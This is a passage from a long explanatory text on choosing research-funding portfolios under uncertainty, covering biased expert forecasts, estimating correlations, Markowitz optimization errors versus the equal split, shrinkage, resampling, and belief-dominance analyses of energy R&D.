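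Programme managers have a reason to overstate their programmes' prospects, since their estimates help determine their budgets. *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* describes this problem at the US Department of Energy, where competition between technology programmes encourages self-serving estimates and reduces trust. It suggests taking technical assumptions mainly from outside experts. Outside experts may depend on the same research money, however, so the Harvard group asked them to rate their own expertise on a six-point scale, to check whether they were unusually optimistic about their specialities or recommended more money for them.

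Data on public works suggest how strong the incentive can be. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013), Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that forecasters had underestimated costs in nine out of ten cases. They argue that honest mistakes would have produced about as many overestimates, and that forecasts would have become more accurate as methods improved. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), Flyvbjerg adds that wishful thinking is not a credible explanation because the forecasters were not beginners.

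Some of the pattern can also arise even when every forecaster is honest, because a government that builds the projects with the lowest estimates will tend to choose ones whose costs were underestimated. The pattern therefore can't prove deception, but a funder has to correct for the error whatever its cause.

A funder could try to detect exaggeration by scoring experts' forecasts against the results. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. An expert who believes a project has a 20 percent chance of success expects a score of 0.16 after saying 20 percent and 0.20 after saying 40. Reporting the probability one believes gives the best expected score, but the difference is small compared with the benefit of a larger budget.

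It also takes many projects to detect a manager who exaggerates. If a manager claims a 40 percent chance for each of ten independent projects and only two succeed, the claim could still be right, because two or fewer successes would occur 17 percent of the time. Ten or fewer successes in 50 such projects would occur well under 1 percent of the time. A large drug company can collect that many results within a few years and can compare a team's claims with industry averages, such as Citeline's 28 percent pass rate for phase 2. An energy agency with a dozen long programmes cannot collect enough results or make such comparisons.

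Scientists may favour their own field even without a budget at stake. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes a test in which researchers forecast whether others could reproduce published laboratory experiments. They gave a chance of at least 75 percent in 63 percent of forecasts about their own specialities and 51 percent of their other forecasts. They were also somewhat less accurate in their own specialities, with an average Brier score of 0.61 against 0.52 elsewhere (lower is better), though this difference could be due to chance. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

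Similarly, *Past speculations of the future* cites an analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys in which the people who rated their own knowledge highest were more optimistic than those who rated theirs slightly lower. The Harvard group considered giving more weight to experts with high self-ratings but did not do so. On this evidence, such weights could have made the forecasts more optimistic without making them more accurate.

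### Asking how projects fail together

Correlations are harder to judge than costs, and there are many more of them. The simplest approach is to ask an expert for the correlation directly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking in two experiments and found this one the most accurate. The experts also considered it less difficult than the alternatives. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging the answers of several experts, or one expert's answers from several methods, improved accuracy further, although each additional expert or method helped less than the one before.

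These results show which method is best, but even that method may not be accurate enough for choosing a research portfolio. Researchers can check an expert's estimate of a correlation only if they know the true correlation. For research, this would require the results of many similar pairs of projects. Experts who estimate single quantities well also don't necessarily estimate correlations well.

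Correlations that experts estimate one pair at a time can contradict one another. Suppose experts say that each pair among three rival designs has a correlation of −0.6, because one design's success tends to come at the expense of the others. If each design has standard deviation σ, the variance of an even split would be σ²[1/3 + (2/3)(−0.6)], which is negative and therefore impossible. With three projects, the common correlation can't be below −0.5.

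Another approach is to ask for a conditional probability: if project 1 succeeds, how likely is project 2 to succeed? Write q for the answer and p₁ and p₂ for the projects' separate chances. Then

correlation = p₁(q − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose project 1 has a 0.5 probability of success and project 2 has a 0.2 probability, which rises to 0.3 if project 1 succeeds. The correlation between their successes is then 0.25. An expert might reasonably feel that the conditional probability should be 0.6 instead of 0.3, but then both projects would succeed 30 percent of the time, although project 2 succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The highest possible conditional probability is 0.4, which gives a correlation of 0.5. An expert asked directly for the correlation could also give an impossible answer, such as 0.7, so the organizers should check both kinds of answers against the success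 probabilities.

Once analysts have consistent numbers, they can simulate the projects together using a normal copula (Clemen and Reilly, 1999). For each run, a computer draws one normally distributed number per project, with the stated correlations between them. It converts each number into a percentile and looks up the cost at that percentile in the expert's distribution for that project. The normal copula is an assumption, and in the earlier example of 150 drugs, two models with the same correlation gave different chances of a very bad result.

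The third approach is to ask about shared causes of failure, as the economists who advised on COVID-19 vaccines did with their four levels. Suppose several projects rely on one assumption, which is true with probability c. If it is true, each project succeeds independently with probability s, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project then has a success probability of cs, and the correlation between any two is s(1 − c)/(1 − cs). The table shows four cases in which every project has a 20 percent chance of success.

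| Chance that the assumption is true | Chance of success if it is true | Correlation between two projects | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 0.06 | 61% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.38 | 39% |
| 25% | 80% | 0.75 | 25% |

Experts who agree that each project has a 20 percent chance of success may still disagree widely about the value of funding five of them, because they disagree about how much the projects depend on a shared assumption. A survey that asks only for success probabilities won't reveal this. Asking about the assumption also makes discussion easier, since experts can explain why they doubt an assumption, but few can explain why a correlation should be 0.3 instead of 0.4.

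This approach also requires fewer answers. If 30 projects each depend on one of five assumptions, experts need to give only 35 probabilities. But the model leaves out any cause that nobody thinks to list, such as the HIV protein fragment that led the University of Queensland to abandon its COVID-19 vaccine.

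## What errors in the inputs do to the optimal portfolio

Even careful experts will get some success probabilities and correlations wrong. Markowitz's formula treats an estimated return of 10 percent exactly like a known one, so a small mistake can change the portfolio completely, especially when the options are similar.

### Two options that look almost the same

Suppose options A and B have the same standard deviation s and a correlation r, and A's expected return is higher by D. If a funder puts a share w into A, the variance of the portfolio is s²[1 − 2(1 − r)w(1 − w)]. Without the terms that don't depend on w, the quantity to maximize is

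wD + λs²(1 − r)w(1 − w)

This changes with w at the rate D + λs²(1 − r)(1 − 2w), which is zero at the best share:

w = 1/2 + D / [2λs²(1 − r)]

The funder starts from an even split and moves towards A in proportion to D. If r is close to 1, the denominator is small and the move is large, because splitting the money then hardly reduces risk.

The table uses λs² = 0.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percent and a λ of 5. The last column gives the loss in certainty equivalent from believing that D is 0.02 when the two options are equal. The certainty equivalent is the riskless return that the funder would consider as good as the portfolio.

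| Correlation | Share of A if D = 0.01 | Share of A if D = 0.02 | Share of A if D = 0.05 | Cost of the mistake (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 55% | 62.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a mistake of two percentage points moves the funder from an even split to funding only A, and the opposite mistake leads it to fund only B. For D = 0.05, the formula allocates 175 percent of the budget to A, but a research funder cannot allocate more than 100 percent.

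Investors who can sell borrowed shares have no such limit. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, describe two shares that each have an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.99. If an investor estimates the first share's return at 9 percent, the optimizer puts 635 percent of the money into it and −535 percent into the other.

If an error e in D moves the share away from its best value and no limit on the shares applies, the funder loses e² / [4λs²(1 − r)]. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) derives a loss that is also exactly quadratic in the error in the shares for portfolios chosen only to minimize variance.

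A funder who ignores the estimates and splits the money evenly loses D² / [4λs²(1 − r)]. The loss from optimizing with an error in D has the same denominator, so optimizing beats the even split only if the error is smaller than D. This holds for any risk aversion and any correlation.

### Why the largest shares go to overestimated options

An optimizer gives the most money to the options with the highest estimated returns, so it tends to favour overestimated ones, just as governments that choose public works by estimated cost tend to pick projects whose costs are underestimated. Suppose ten projects all have a true expected return of 10, and reviewers' estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 13.1 on average. A funder who backs that project will therefore expect about 13.1 but get 10 on average, even though the reviewers have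 no bias. The optimizer also tends to favour options whose variances or correlations are underestimated, so the portfolio's risk tends to be underestimated too.

More options also mean more inputs to get wrong. Ten options require 65 inputs (10 expected returns, 10 variances and 45 correlations), and thirty require 495. *Computing Efficient Frontiers* notes that, for investors who use past data, a longer record reduces the estimation error, but the older part may describe a market that no longer exists.

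In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) considered the amplification of input errors the major problem with the method and a good reason for many fund managers' indifference to it. He wrote that without limits on each asset's share of the portfolio, the results can be worse than those of equal weighting. In *Efficient Asset Management* (1998), he described the effect as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". He still preferred optimization to many improvised methods, as long as investors adjusted the inputs and limited the shares.

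Mark Kritzman replied in 2006 that talk of "error maximization" was hype, and Michaud (2019) published a rebuttal. Kritzman has a point, because very wrong portfolio weights don't always do much harm. If the investor in the example above can't sell borrowed shares and puts everything into the first share, the portfolio's standard deviation is 20 percent instead of 19.95, because the two shares are so alike. The same mistake does more harm when similar-looking options have different true returns, which is more likely for research projects than for shares with a correlation of 0.99.

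### Which errors cost the most

In 1993, Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba measured how much certainty-equivalent return an investor who cannot sell short loses through errors in each kind of input. Errors in expected returns mattered about twenty times as much as errors in covariances, according to *Portfolio Optimization with Estimation Errors* (2024). Errors in variances also mattered much less than errors in expected returns.

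The two-option example gives a similar ratio. Options A and B have expected returns of 10 and 8 percent, standard deviations of 20 percent each and a correlation of 0.5, with λ = 5. Overestimating A's return by a tenth lowers the investor's certainty-equivalent return by 0.025 percentage points, and overestimating the correlation by a tenth lowers it by about 0.0012 percentage points.

However, overestimating A's variance by a tenth causes a loss of 0.027 points, slightly more than the error in its return. With λ = 2.5, the loss from the error in the return is three times the loss from the error in the variance. Which error matters more therefore depends on the investor's risk aversion, since a very cautious investor hardly uses the expected returns. *Equity Optimization Issues*, a paper from Michaud's company, calls the belief that investors can ignore errors in risk estimates a widespread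 fallacy of fund management. The company sells its own optimization method, so it has an interest in the question.

Expected returns are also the hardest inputs to estimate from past data. Suppose A's true expected return is 2 points higher than B's, the two are uncorrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 20 percent a year. After T years, the estimate of the difference typically has an error of 28/√T points. This is 9 points after ten years and falls to 2, the size of the true difference, only after 200 years. Using daily instead of yearly prices improves the estimates of variances and correlations but barely helps with expected returns, because an average return over ten years depends almost entirely on the first and last prices.

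A high correlation has a compensating advantage when the inputs are estimated from data. If two shares move together, chance raises or lowers their past averages together, so the difference between the averages is more accurate. Experts' guesses about two similar projects lack this advantage unless the experts make the same mistake about both. The jump to 100 percent in the table is therefore a bigger danger for a research funder than for an investor with price records.

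### Optimized portfolios against the equal split

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), is the best-known test of optimization with estimated inputs. It compares 14 models with an equal split among the assets, using seven sets of monthly returns that include US sectors and industries, national stock markets, and groups of shares sorted by company size and book value. The models include Markowitz's original, several designed to reduce estimation error, and some that ignore expected returns.

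Each month, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the next month. They judged the models by certainty equivalent, by the amount of trading, and by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation. No model consistently beat the equal split.

*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test with data up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's original model, without limits on the shares. The first three columns of results come from the 2006 draft by DeMiguel and colleagues, and the last three from the replication, which also deducted trading costs. "With hindsight" means that the optimizer used the whole record, including the months it was tested on.

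| Assets | Equal split, 2006 | Optimized, 2006 | With hindsight, 2006 | Equal split, 2024 | Optimized, 2024 | With hindsight, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (US sectors and market) | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 9 (national and world indexes) | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 24 (US shares by size and value, plus four factors) | 0.18 | −0.00 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

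With hindsight, the optimizer always beats the equal split by a wide margin, so the potential gains are large. In the first test, estimation error eliminated all of these gains. In the replication, the optimizer clearly beat the equal split on the third set but still lost on the other two.

The optimizer's shares were sometimes absurd. In the national markets data, the share in the world index ranged from −80,009 to +256,461 percent. This is partly because DeMiguel and colleagues rescaled the holdings to add up to 100 percent, which means dividing by almost zero when purchases and short sales nearly cancel out.

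For a research funder, the version of Markowitz's model without short selling is a better guide. In the 2006 draft, its Sharpe ratio was lower than the equal split's on four of the six datasets in the main tables and higher on the other two. In the replication, its ratio was higher on five of six, though only two of these differences were statistically significant.

### How much history an optimizer needs

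DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how long a record an investor would need. If the investor knows the covariances and estimates the expected returns of N assets from M months of data, optimization does better on average only if

S₁² − S₂² > N/M

Here S₁ is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₂ is that of the equal split. If these are 0.15 and 0.12 a month, an investor with 25 assets needs about 3,090 months of data, or 257 years. If the investor also has to estimate the covariances, their fuller formula gives about 3,240 months, so errors in the expected returns account for almost all of the requirement. Their own figures, based on American shares, are around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

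The second figure became a popular claim that investors need five hundred years of data, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used that claim to argue for simple rules. Collins found in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind the claim was less clear-cut. The number also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.15, the data required for 25 assets falls from about 3,090 months to 977, or 81 years. DeMiguel and colleagues intended the equal split as a benchmark and did not recommend it as a strategy.

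Several economists disputed the result. In a 2010 article, *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman and two co-authors blamed the practice of estimating expected returns from short samples, and argued that optimized portfolios did better with longer samples or merely plausible assumptions. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek thought the design of the test put optimization at a disadvantage. According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), they found that the optimizer beat the equal split on most of the datasets once they gave it the same target return as the equal split.

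The replication gives these critics some support. Gelmini and Uberti found that models had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 in the original study. Chance alone would produce about 7 at their threshold of 10 percent. The number falls to 8 if the models use only 60 months of data and rises to 24 if they use all the data available at each date. But no model won on every dataset and measure. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the additional wins mostly to the greater volatility of recent markets.

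An investor therefore can't tell in advance which model will perform best. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, also warns that choosing only a few datasets can bias such comparisons. He tested 13 rules that had been claimed to beat 1/N on many more datasets. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, conclude that if the theory needs this much data, its practical value is seriously doubtful.

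### Shrinking the estimates

A statistical remedy called shrinkage moves every estimate towards a common average. The new estimate is (1 − φ) times the old one plus φ times the average, where φ lies between 0 and 1. It assumes that the options are broadly similar, so that an unusually high estimate is probably partly an error. If the true returns have a standard deviation of τ around their average and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of t, the best value is

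φ = t² / (τ² + t²)

Suppose reviewers give one project an expected return of 10 when the average is 6. If true returns typically differ from the average by 2 and reviewers typically err by 4, then φ = 4²/(2² + 4²) = 0.8, and the funder should use an expected return of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

Investors estimate φ from past returns. In the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.66, which was too little shrinkage. A funder without any history has to guess how reliable the reviewers are, but that means guessing one number instead of 65.

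The next table shows how much shrinkage can reduce the expected loss relative to a funder who knows the true returns. Losses are in arbitrary units, for several options with equal variances and correlations and no limits on the shares.

| Spread of true returns (τ) | Typical error (t) | Equal split | Estimates as given | Estimates with the best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
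| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |

If the errors are twice as large as the true differences, using the estimates as given loses four times as much as ignoring them, and even ideal shrinkage is only slightly better than the equal split. In this case, an overconfident funder who believes the typical error is 2 when it is really 4 will shrink the estimates by only half and lose 5, more than with the equal split.

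### Starting from an existing portfolio

Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed another method at Goldman Sachs in 1990. It starts from the shares that investors already hold and calculates which expected returns would make those shares optimal. The investor using the method then adjusts these returns to fit their own views, giving more weight to the views they are more confident in.

With two options, the formula for the best share can be rearranged to D = λs²(1 − r)(2w − 1), which gives the difference in return that would justify a given share. A funder that spends 70 percent on A, with λs² = 0.2 and r = 0.5, is acting as if A's return were higher by 0.04. If a new panel estimates no difference in return between A and B, and the funder trusts the panel as much as the old budget, it should use the average of 0.04 and 0, D = 0.02, and cut A's share to 60 percent.

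The Black-Litterman method assumes that the starting portfolio is a good one. This is plausible for shares, because many investors have set the prices with their own money. *Deconstructing Black-Litterman*, which comes from a competitor, Michaud's company, disputes the assumption even for shares and adds that the method often leads to large short positions. A research funder has no market prices and would have to start from its current budget, which may reflect habit or politics. Chan and Anadon's results suggest that the American energy research budget of 2009 would have been a poor starting point.

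### Averaging over possible inputs

Michaud's own remedy is resampling, which he and his colleagues describe in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*. A computer draws many sets of inputs that are consistent with the data, calculates the best portfolio for each set, and averages these portfolios. In the two-option example with a correlation of 0.9 and an estimated D of 0.02, the funder puts everything into A without resampling. With resampling, if the estimate has a standard error of 0.02, some draws produce portfolios that include B, and the average share of A is about 80 percent.

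Resampling can work without historical data if experts provide ranges instead of single numbers. However, the draws centre on the original estimate, so resampling can't correct a bias that all the experts share, and ranges that are too narrow lead to too little averaging. Resampling also doesn't always help when data exist. *When Michaud Optimization Fails*, written by supporters of the method, reports that it did worse than Markowitz's method in about 30 percent of simulated cases.

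### Limits on the shares and fewer inputs

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum and a maximum share for each option. DeMiguel and colleagues show that a ban on short selling has the same effect as raising the expected returns of the assets that the optimizer would otherwise sell short, so it works like shrinkage. According to *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026), Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma proved a similar result for covariances in 2003.

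One of the better models in the 2006 draft minimized variance but gave each asset at least half of an equal share. Setting such limits requires no data, so a research funder can use them straight away. This approach is based on the assumption that extreme shares usually result from errors, and it costs money when one option really is far better than the rest.

Investors can also reduce the number of inputs. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) recommends removing some assets before optimizing because in practice each one adds estimation error, although in theory an additional asset can only help. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for rules that use variances but no correlations. Such rules need ten inputs for ten options if the investor also ignores expected returns.

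Ignoring expected returns works fairly well for shares but would be a serious mistake for research. A project that is certain to fail has a variance of zero, so a funder who only minimized variance would put the whole budget into such projects. Among projects that either succeed or fail, with the same payoff for success and less than a 50 percent chance of it, the one least likely to succeed has the lowest variance.

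*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization* cites a 2012 proof that the portfolio with the best worst case approaches an equal split as the investor's doubts about the whole distribution of returns grow without limit. DeMiguel and colleagues note that in an earlier model, where the investor doubts only the expected returns and trusts the covariances, extreme caution leads instead to the portfolio with the lowest variance. In research planning, that would again mean choosing the hopeless projects.

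The equal split also has an advantage in finance that it lacks in research. When investors expect a company to do badly, they pay less for its shares until the expected return is again comparable to that of others. The true differences in expected return between shares are therefore small, and ignoring them does little harm. Research proposals have no such price adjustment, so one with a 2 percent chance of success may cost as much as one with a 50 percent chance. Reviewers who are often wrong by ten percentage points can still tell these two apart. A funder without a record of past results could use reviewers' estimates to remove the clearly weak proposals, then divide the budget almost equally among the rest unless the estimated differences are larger than the reviewers' likely errors.

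## Choosing a portfolio when experts disagree

Shrinkage and resampling both start from a single set of estimates, so when experts disagree, a funder first has to average their answers. Alternatively, the funder can keep each expert's beliefs separate, as a full set of probabilities for the outcomes, and look for portfolios that do well under all of them.

### Maximin, regret and dominance

Suppose two experts assess five portfolios that cost the same. The table gives the expected benefit of each portfolio according to each expert. For each expert, a portfolio's regret is how far its expected benefit falls below that of the expert's best portfolio.

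| Portfolio | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 10.5 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 13 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

A funder who averages the two experts' estimates chooses A. Under the maximin rule, the funder chooses C, which has the best worst-case result. Under minimax regret, the funder chooses B, which has the lowest maximum regret.

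Belief dominance lets the funder narrow the choice without adopting any of these rules. One portfolio dominates another if it is at least as good under every belief and better under at least one. B dominates D, so the funder can discard D and keep the other four.

The undominated portfolios include the best choice for every possible weighting of the experts. A is best if expert 1 gets more than 46 percent of the weight, C if expert 1 gets less than a third, and B in between. E is not best under any weighting, but a funder might choose it for reasons outside the calculation, such as political support.

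A funder can also limit how much the experts' weights vary. Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke (2012), in *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, study research funders who are unsure how to weight their experts. In the example, a funder who gives each expert at least 40 percent of the weight and plans for the worst weighting within that limit would choose B.

### Thirteen energy portfolios out of 243

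Baker, Bosetti and Salo, in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, applied belief dominance to energy research as a proof of concept. They treated the Harvard, FEEM and Amherst (UMass) surveys as three separate beliefs. Each of five technologies could receive low, middle or high funding, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios.

They ran GCAM, a model of the world's energy system, economy and climate, 1,000 times with different technology costs, and reweighted the runs for each portfolio and belief, as Chan and Anadon did. They aimed to limit warming to about 2°C at the lowest expected cost. They counted research spending at four times its actual amount because the money could have paid for other valuable research.

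The table shows the 13 portfolios they report as undominated. All 13 have high funding for bio-electricity. The last three columns give the expected total cost under each belief, in billions of dollars.

| Portfolio | Solar | Nuclear | Biofuels | Carbon capture | Research budget | Harvard | FEEM | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Middle | Middle | Low | 47 | 22,671 | 25,442 | 15,142 |
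| 2 | Low | Middle | Middle | Middle | 59 | 21,806 | 24,434 | 15,213 |
| 3 | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | 61 | 21,659 | 24,379 | 15,528 |
| 4 | Low | Middle | High | Middle | 75 | 21,654 | 24,188 | 15,720 |
| 5 | Middle | Middle | High | Middle | 78 | 21,513 | 24,163 | 16,162 |
| 6 | Low | High | Middle | Low | 206 | 22,744 | 25,468 | 15,153 |
| 7 | Low | High | Low | Middle | 215 | 21,417 | 24,307 | 20,029 |
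| 8 | Low | High | Middle | Middle | 218 | 21,929 | 24,525 | 15,301 |
| 9 | Middle | High | Middle | Middle | 220 | 21,741 | 24,548 | 15,509 |
| 10 | Low | High | High | Middle | 234 | 21,770 | 24,327 | 15,509 |
| 11 | Middle | High | High | Middle | 237 | 21,588 | 24,345 | 15,813 |
| 12 | High | Middle | Low | High | 239 | 21,325 | 22,747 | 20,003 |
| 13 | High | High | Low | High | 398 | 21,581 | 22,901 | 19,324 |

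Baker and colleagues label the research budgets as millions of dollars a year, but the figures appear to be billions of dollars over 20 years. *Too early to pick winners* (Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2014) lists the annual budgets in the three surveys, which average $1.29 billion for middle-level nuclear research. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 20 years of this spending has a present value of $19.2 billion, which matches the 19.2 that Baker and colleagues print for that level.

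Three of the 13 portfolios also fail the definition according to the printed costs. Under all three beliefs, portfolio 6 costs more than 1, 7 more than 12, and 8 more than 2. Removing them does not change the main findings, since the other ten all have high funding for bio-electricity and none has low funding for nuclear power.

Portfolio 12 is the cheapest under the Harvard and FEEM beliefs, so a funder following the majority of panels would choose it. Compared with portfolio 2, it saves $481 billion under Harvard's beliefs and $1,687 billion under FEEM's, but costs $4,790 billion more under UMass's. If Harvard and FEEM get equal weight, portfolio 12 is best only if UMass gets less than about 17 percent of the weight. Baker and colleagues tried about 5,150 weightings of the three panels, and portfolio 12 was among the worst three in half of them.

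Portfolio 2 is best when the experts' beliefs are weighted equally. It ranked first or second in half of the weightings, though it sometimes fell to tenth. Minimax regret leads to portfolio 5, whose largest regret is $1,416 billion. Maximin leads to portfolio 12. FEEM's beliefs give the highest cost for every portfolio, so they alone determine the maximin choice. A funder can also compare weighted averages of each portfolio's worst and best results. Portfolio 12 is then best only if the worst result gets more than about 82 percent of the weight.

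Here, maximin produces a research budget three times as large as minimax regret does. The FEEM beliefs decide the result, and under them the two portfolios with high funding for both solar power and carbon capture are much cheaper than the rest. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis, in *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D*, used the same three surveys but found that maximin tended to produce smaller research budgets than minimax regret.

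### Core and borderline projects

Baker and colleagues also use the undominated portfolios to judge individual projects. A project is in the core if every undominated portfolio includes it, excluded if none does, and borderline otherwise. Counting each funding level of each technology as a project gives 15 projects. Only high funding for bio-electricity is in the core. Low funding for nuclear power and the two lower levels for bio-electricity are excluded, and the remaining 11 projects are borderline.

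A core project is one that appears in every undominated portfolio, so a funder who rejects it will end up with a dominated portfolio, whatever else it funds. Except in the case of exact ties, this remains true when the funder narrows its set of beliefs. If portfolio B is at least as good as portfolio D under every belief, it is still at least as good after the funder drops some of them. D can become undominated only if it ties with B under all the remaining beliefs, as happens when B was better under just one belief and the funder drops that belief.

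More research into the experts' disagreements should therefore concentrate on the borderline projects, since research that only narrows the range of beliefs can't overturn the other decisions. In the energy study, the borderline projects differ a lot in how contested they are. Mid-level nuclear funding is in the best portfolio in 98 percent of weightings. High biofuels funding is in the best portfolio in only 16 percent, but it is in at least one of the top three in 79 percent, so it is a reasonable compromise.

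These categories come from robust portfolio modelling, which Salo developed with Juuso Liesiö and Pekka Mild in 2007 and 2008. The funder scores projects on several criteria but need not give exact scores or weights. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. X scores 8 for scientific merit and 4 for public benefit, while Y scores 5 and 6. X is better if merit gets more than 40 percent of the weight. If the funder knows only that merit should get between 50 and 70 percent, X is in the core and Y is excluded. If reviewers are also unsure whether X's merit score is 6 or 8, both projects become borderline. Liesiö and Salo later extended the method to uncertain probabilities and attitudes to risk.

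### Adding disagreement between climate models

All the costs in the table depend on a single model. Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, added three models of the economic damage from climate change: DICE, FUND and PAGE. Pairing each model with each of the three surveys gives nine beliefs. The US government has averaged these models to estimate the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide, but averaging hides their differences.

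The number of undominated portfolios depended on climate policy. It was 16 with a worldwide carbon tax of $125 per tonne, 37 with a tax of $50 and 56 with no limit on emissions. A strict policy keeps warming low, so the damage models' estimates differ less. Four portfolios were undominated under all three policies.

With the $125 tax, every undominated portfolio has high funding for solar power and bio-electricity. Solar power was one of the most contested technologies in the earlier study. Except in exact ties, adding beliefs alone can't move a project into the core, so this change must come from the new objective, which includes climate damage and replaces the 2°C target with a tax.

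There was more disagreement about nuclear power. Almost every weighting of the surveys favours high nuclear funding under DICE, but middle funding under FUND and PAGE. The tax keeps warming below 2.5°C. In this range, FUND estimates a net benefit from better harvests and lower heating bills, and PAGE assumes that people can adapt to most economic effects. DICE estimates the highest cost for each additional bit of warming, so a successful but expensive nuclear programme is worth the most under DICE. The result also depends on GCAM's assumption that public opposition, accidents and waste will not limit nuclear power.

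Kanyako and colleagues caution that they included only five technologies. If they added wind power, for example, which competes with solar, high solar funding might not remain in the core.

### Is disagreement a reason to diversify?

Diaz Anadon and colleagues argue that disagreement among experts is a reason to fund a broad range of technologies. They combined the answers of 114 experts in the three surveys. Each of the five technologies had the highest or second-highest median return to research in at least one survey, and only carbon capture did so in two. In most cases, disagreement between experts accounted for more than half of the total variance. They concluded that it was too early to choose the best technologies and that funders should keep several options open.

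A funder who maximizes the average of the experts' estimates has no reason to split the budget just because the experts disagree. Suppose expert 1 expects a benefit of 10 for each unit of money spent on A and 2 for each unit spent on B, while expert 2 expects 2 and 9. The averages are 6 for A and 5.5 for B, so the funder should put everything into A, as if both experts had given those averages.

A maximin funder would put 47 percent into A and get 5.7 whichever expert is right, instead of risking a benefit of only 2. This lowers the average benefit by about 0.3, and it makes sense only if the experts disagree about which option is better. If expert 1 expects 10 from A and 5 from B while expert 2 expects 2 and 1, their estimates differ by a factor of five, but A is better than B or any mixture of the two under both estimates.

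The argument for spreading money is stronger if returns diminish, as Diaz Anadon and colleagues found for almost all the technologies. Diminishing returns give funders a reason to diversify even if the experts agree, and disagreement often strengthens that reason by bringing the average estimates for the technologies closer together.

A funder does not always need to split the money to keep its options open. Suppose A's first-year result is enough to show which expert was right, and the funder then moves everything to the better option. Funding only A in the first year yields an expected total of 6 + 9.5 = 15.5 over the two years, compared with 5.75 + 9.5 = 15.25 for an even split. Splitting can be better if A's result reveals little about B, or if B's researchers would leave the field without funding.

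Some of the disagreement may also come from how the surveys defined funding levels. High funding for solar power meant $342 million a year in the FEEM survey and $4.1 billion in Harvard's. For carbon capture, it meant $108 million in the UMass survey and $22.5 billion in Harvard's. Experts asked about such different budgets can give different answers even if they agree about the technology.

Diaz Anadon and colleagues acknowledge that funders must combine the cost estimates with an economic model. When Baker and colleagues did this, they found agreement on bio-electricity despite the conflicting surveys. In a 2017 review, Anadón and colleagues also reported conclusions that held across surveys, models and decision methods. According to The Pig Site's *Research* (2017), they named electricity storage and carbon capture as priorities, although three of them had earlier thought it too early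 to pick winners.

A funder may also diversify because projects that use the same approach tend to fail together. *If You Had One Shot*, a 2025 working paper on drug research, models firms that can run only one experiment and firms that can run several. Firms with one tend to choose the most promising approach, so many choose the same one. Firms with several spread them across approaches to avoid failing everywhere at once. They do this even if they agree about which approach is best.

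### Choosing with very little information

A funder may not have even one complete set of probabilities. In distributionally robust optimization, the funder specifies only what it knows, such as a range and an average for each return, and chooses the portfolio that does best under the worst distribution consistent with those facts. Suppose a project costs 4 and yields between 0 and 20. A funder who considers only the range must plan for a yield of 0 and reject the project. If the funder also knows that the average yield is at least 6, it can expect to gain at least 2 and should accept. In simulated research portfolios, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* reports that using such information improved results by up to 70 percent on average, compared with using only the range.

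Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic about correlation. If a funder needs one success and knows only that two projects each have a 20 percent chance, the worst case is that they always succeed or fail together. The second project then appears to add nothing, although it would raise the chance of a success to 36 percent if the two were independent.

Sometimes experts can only rank the options. Börner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *On Capital Allocation under Information Constraints*, consider an investor choosing among start-up companies. The output of company i is

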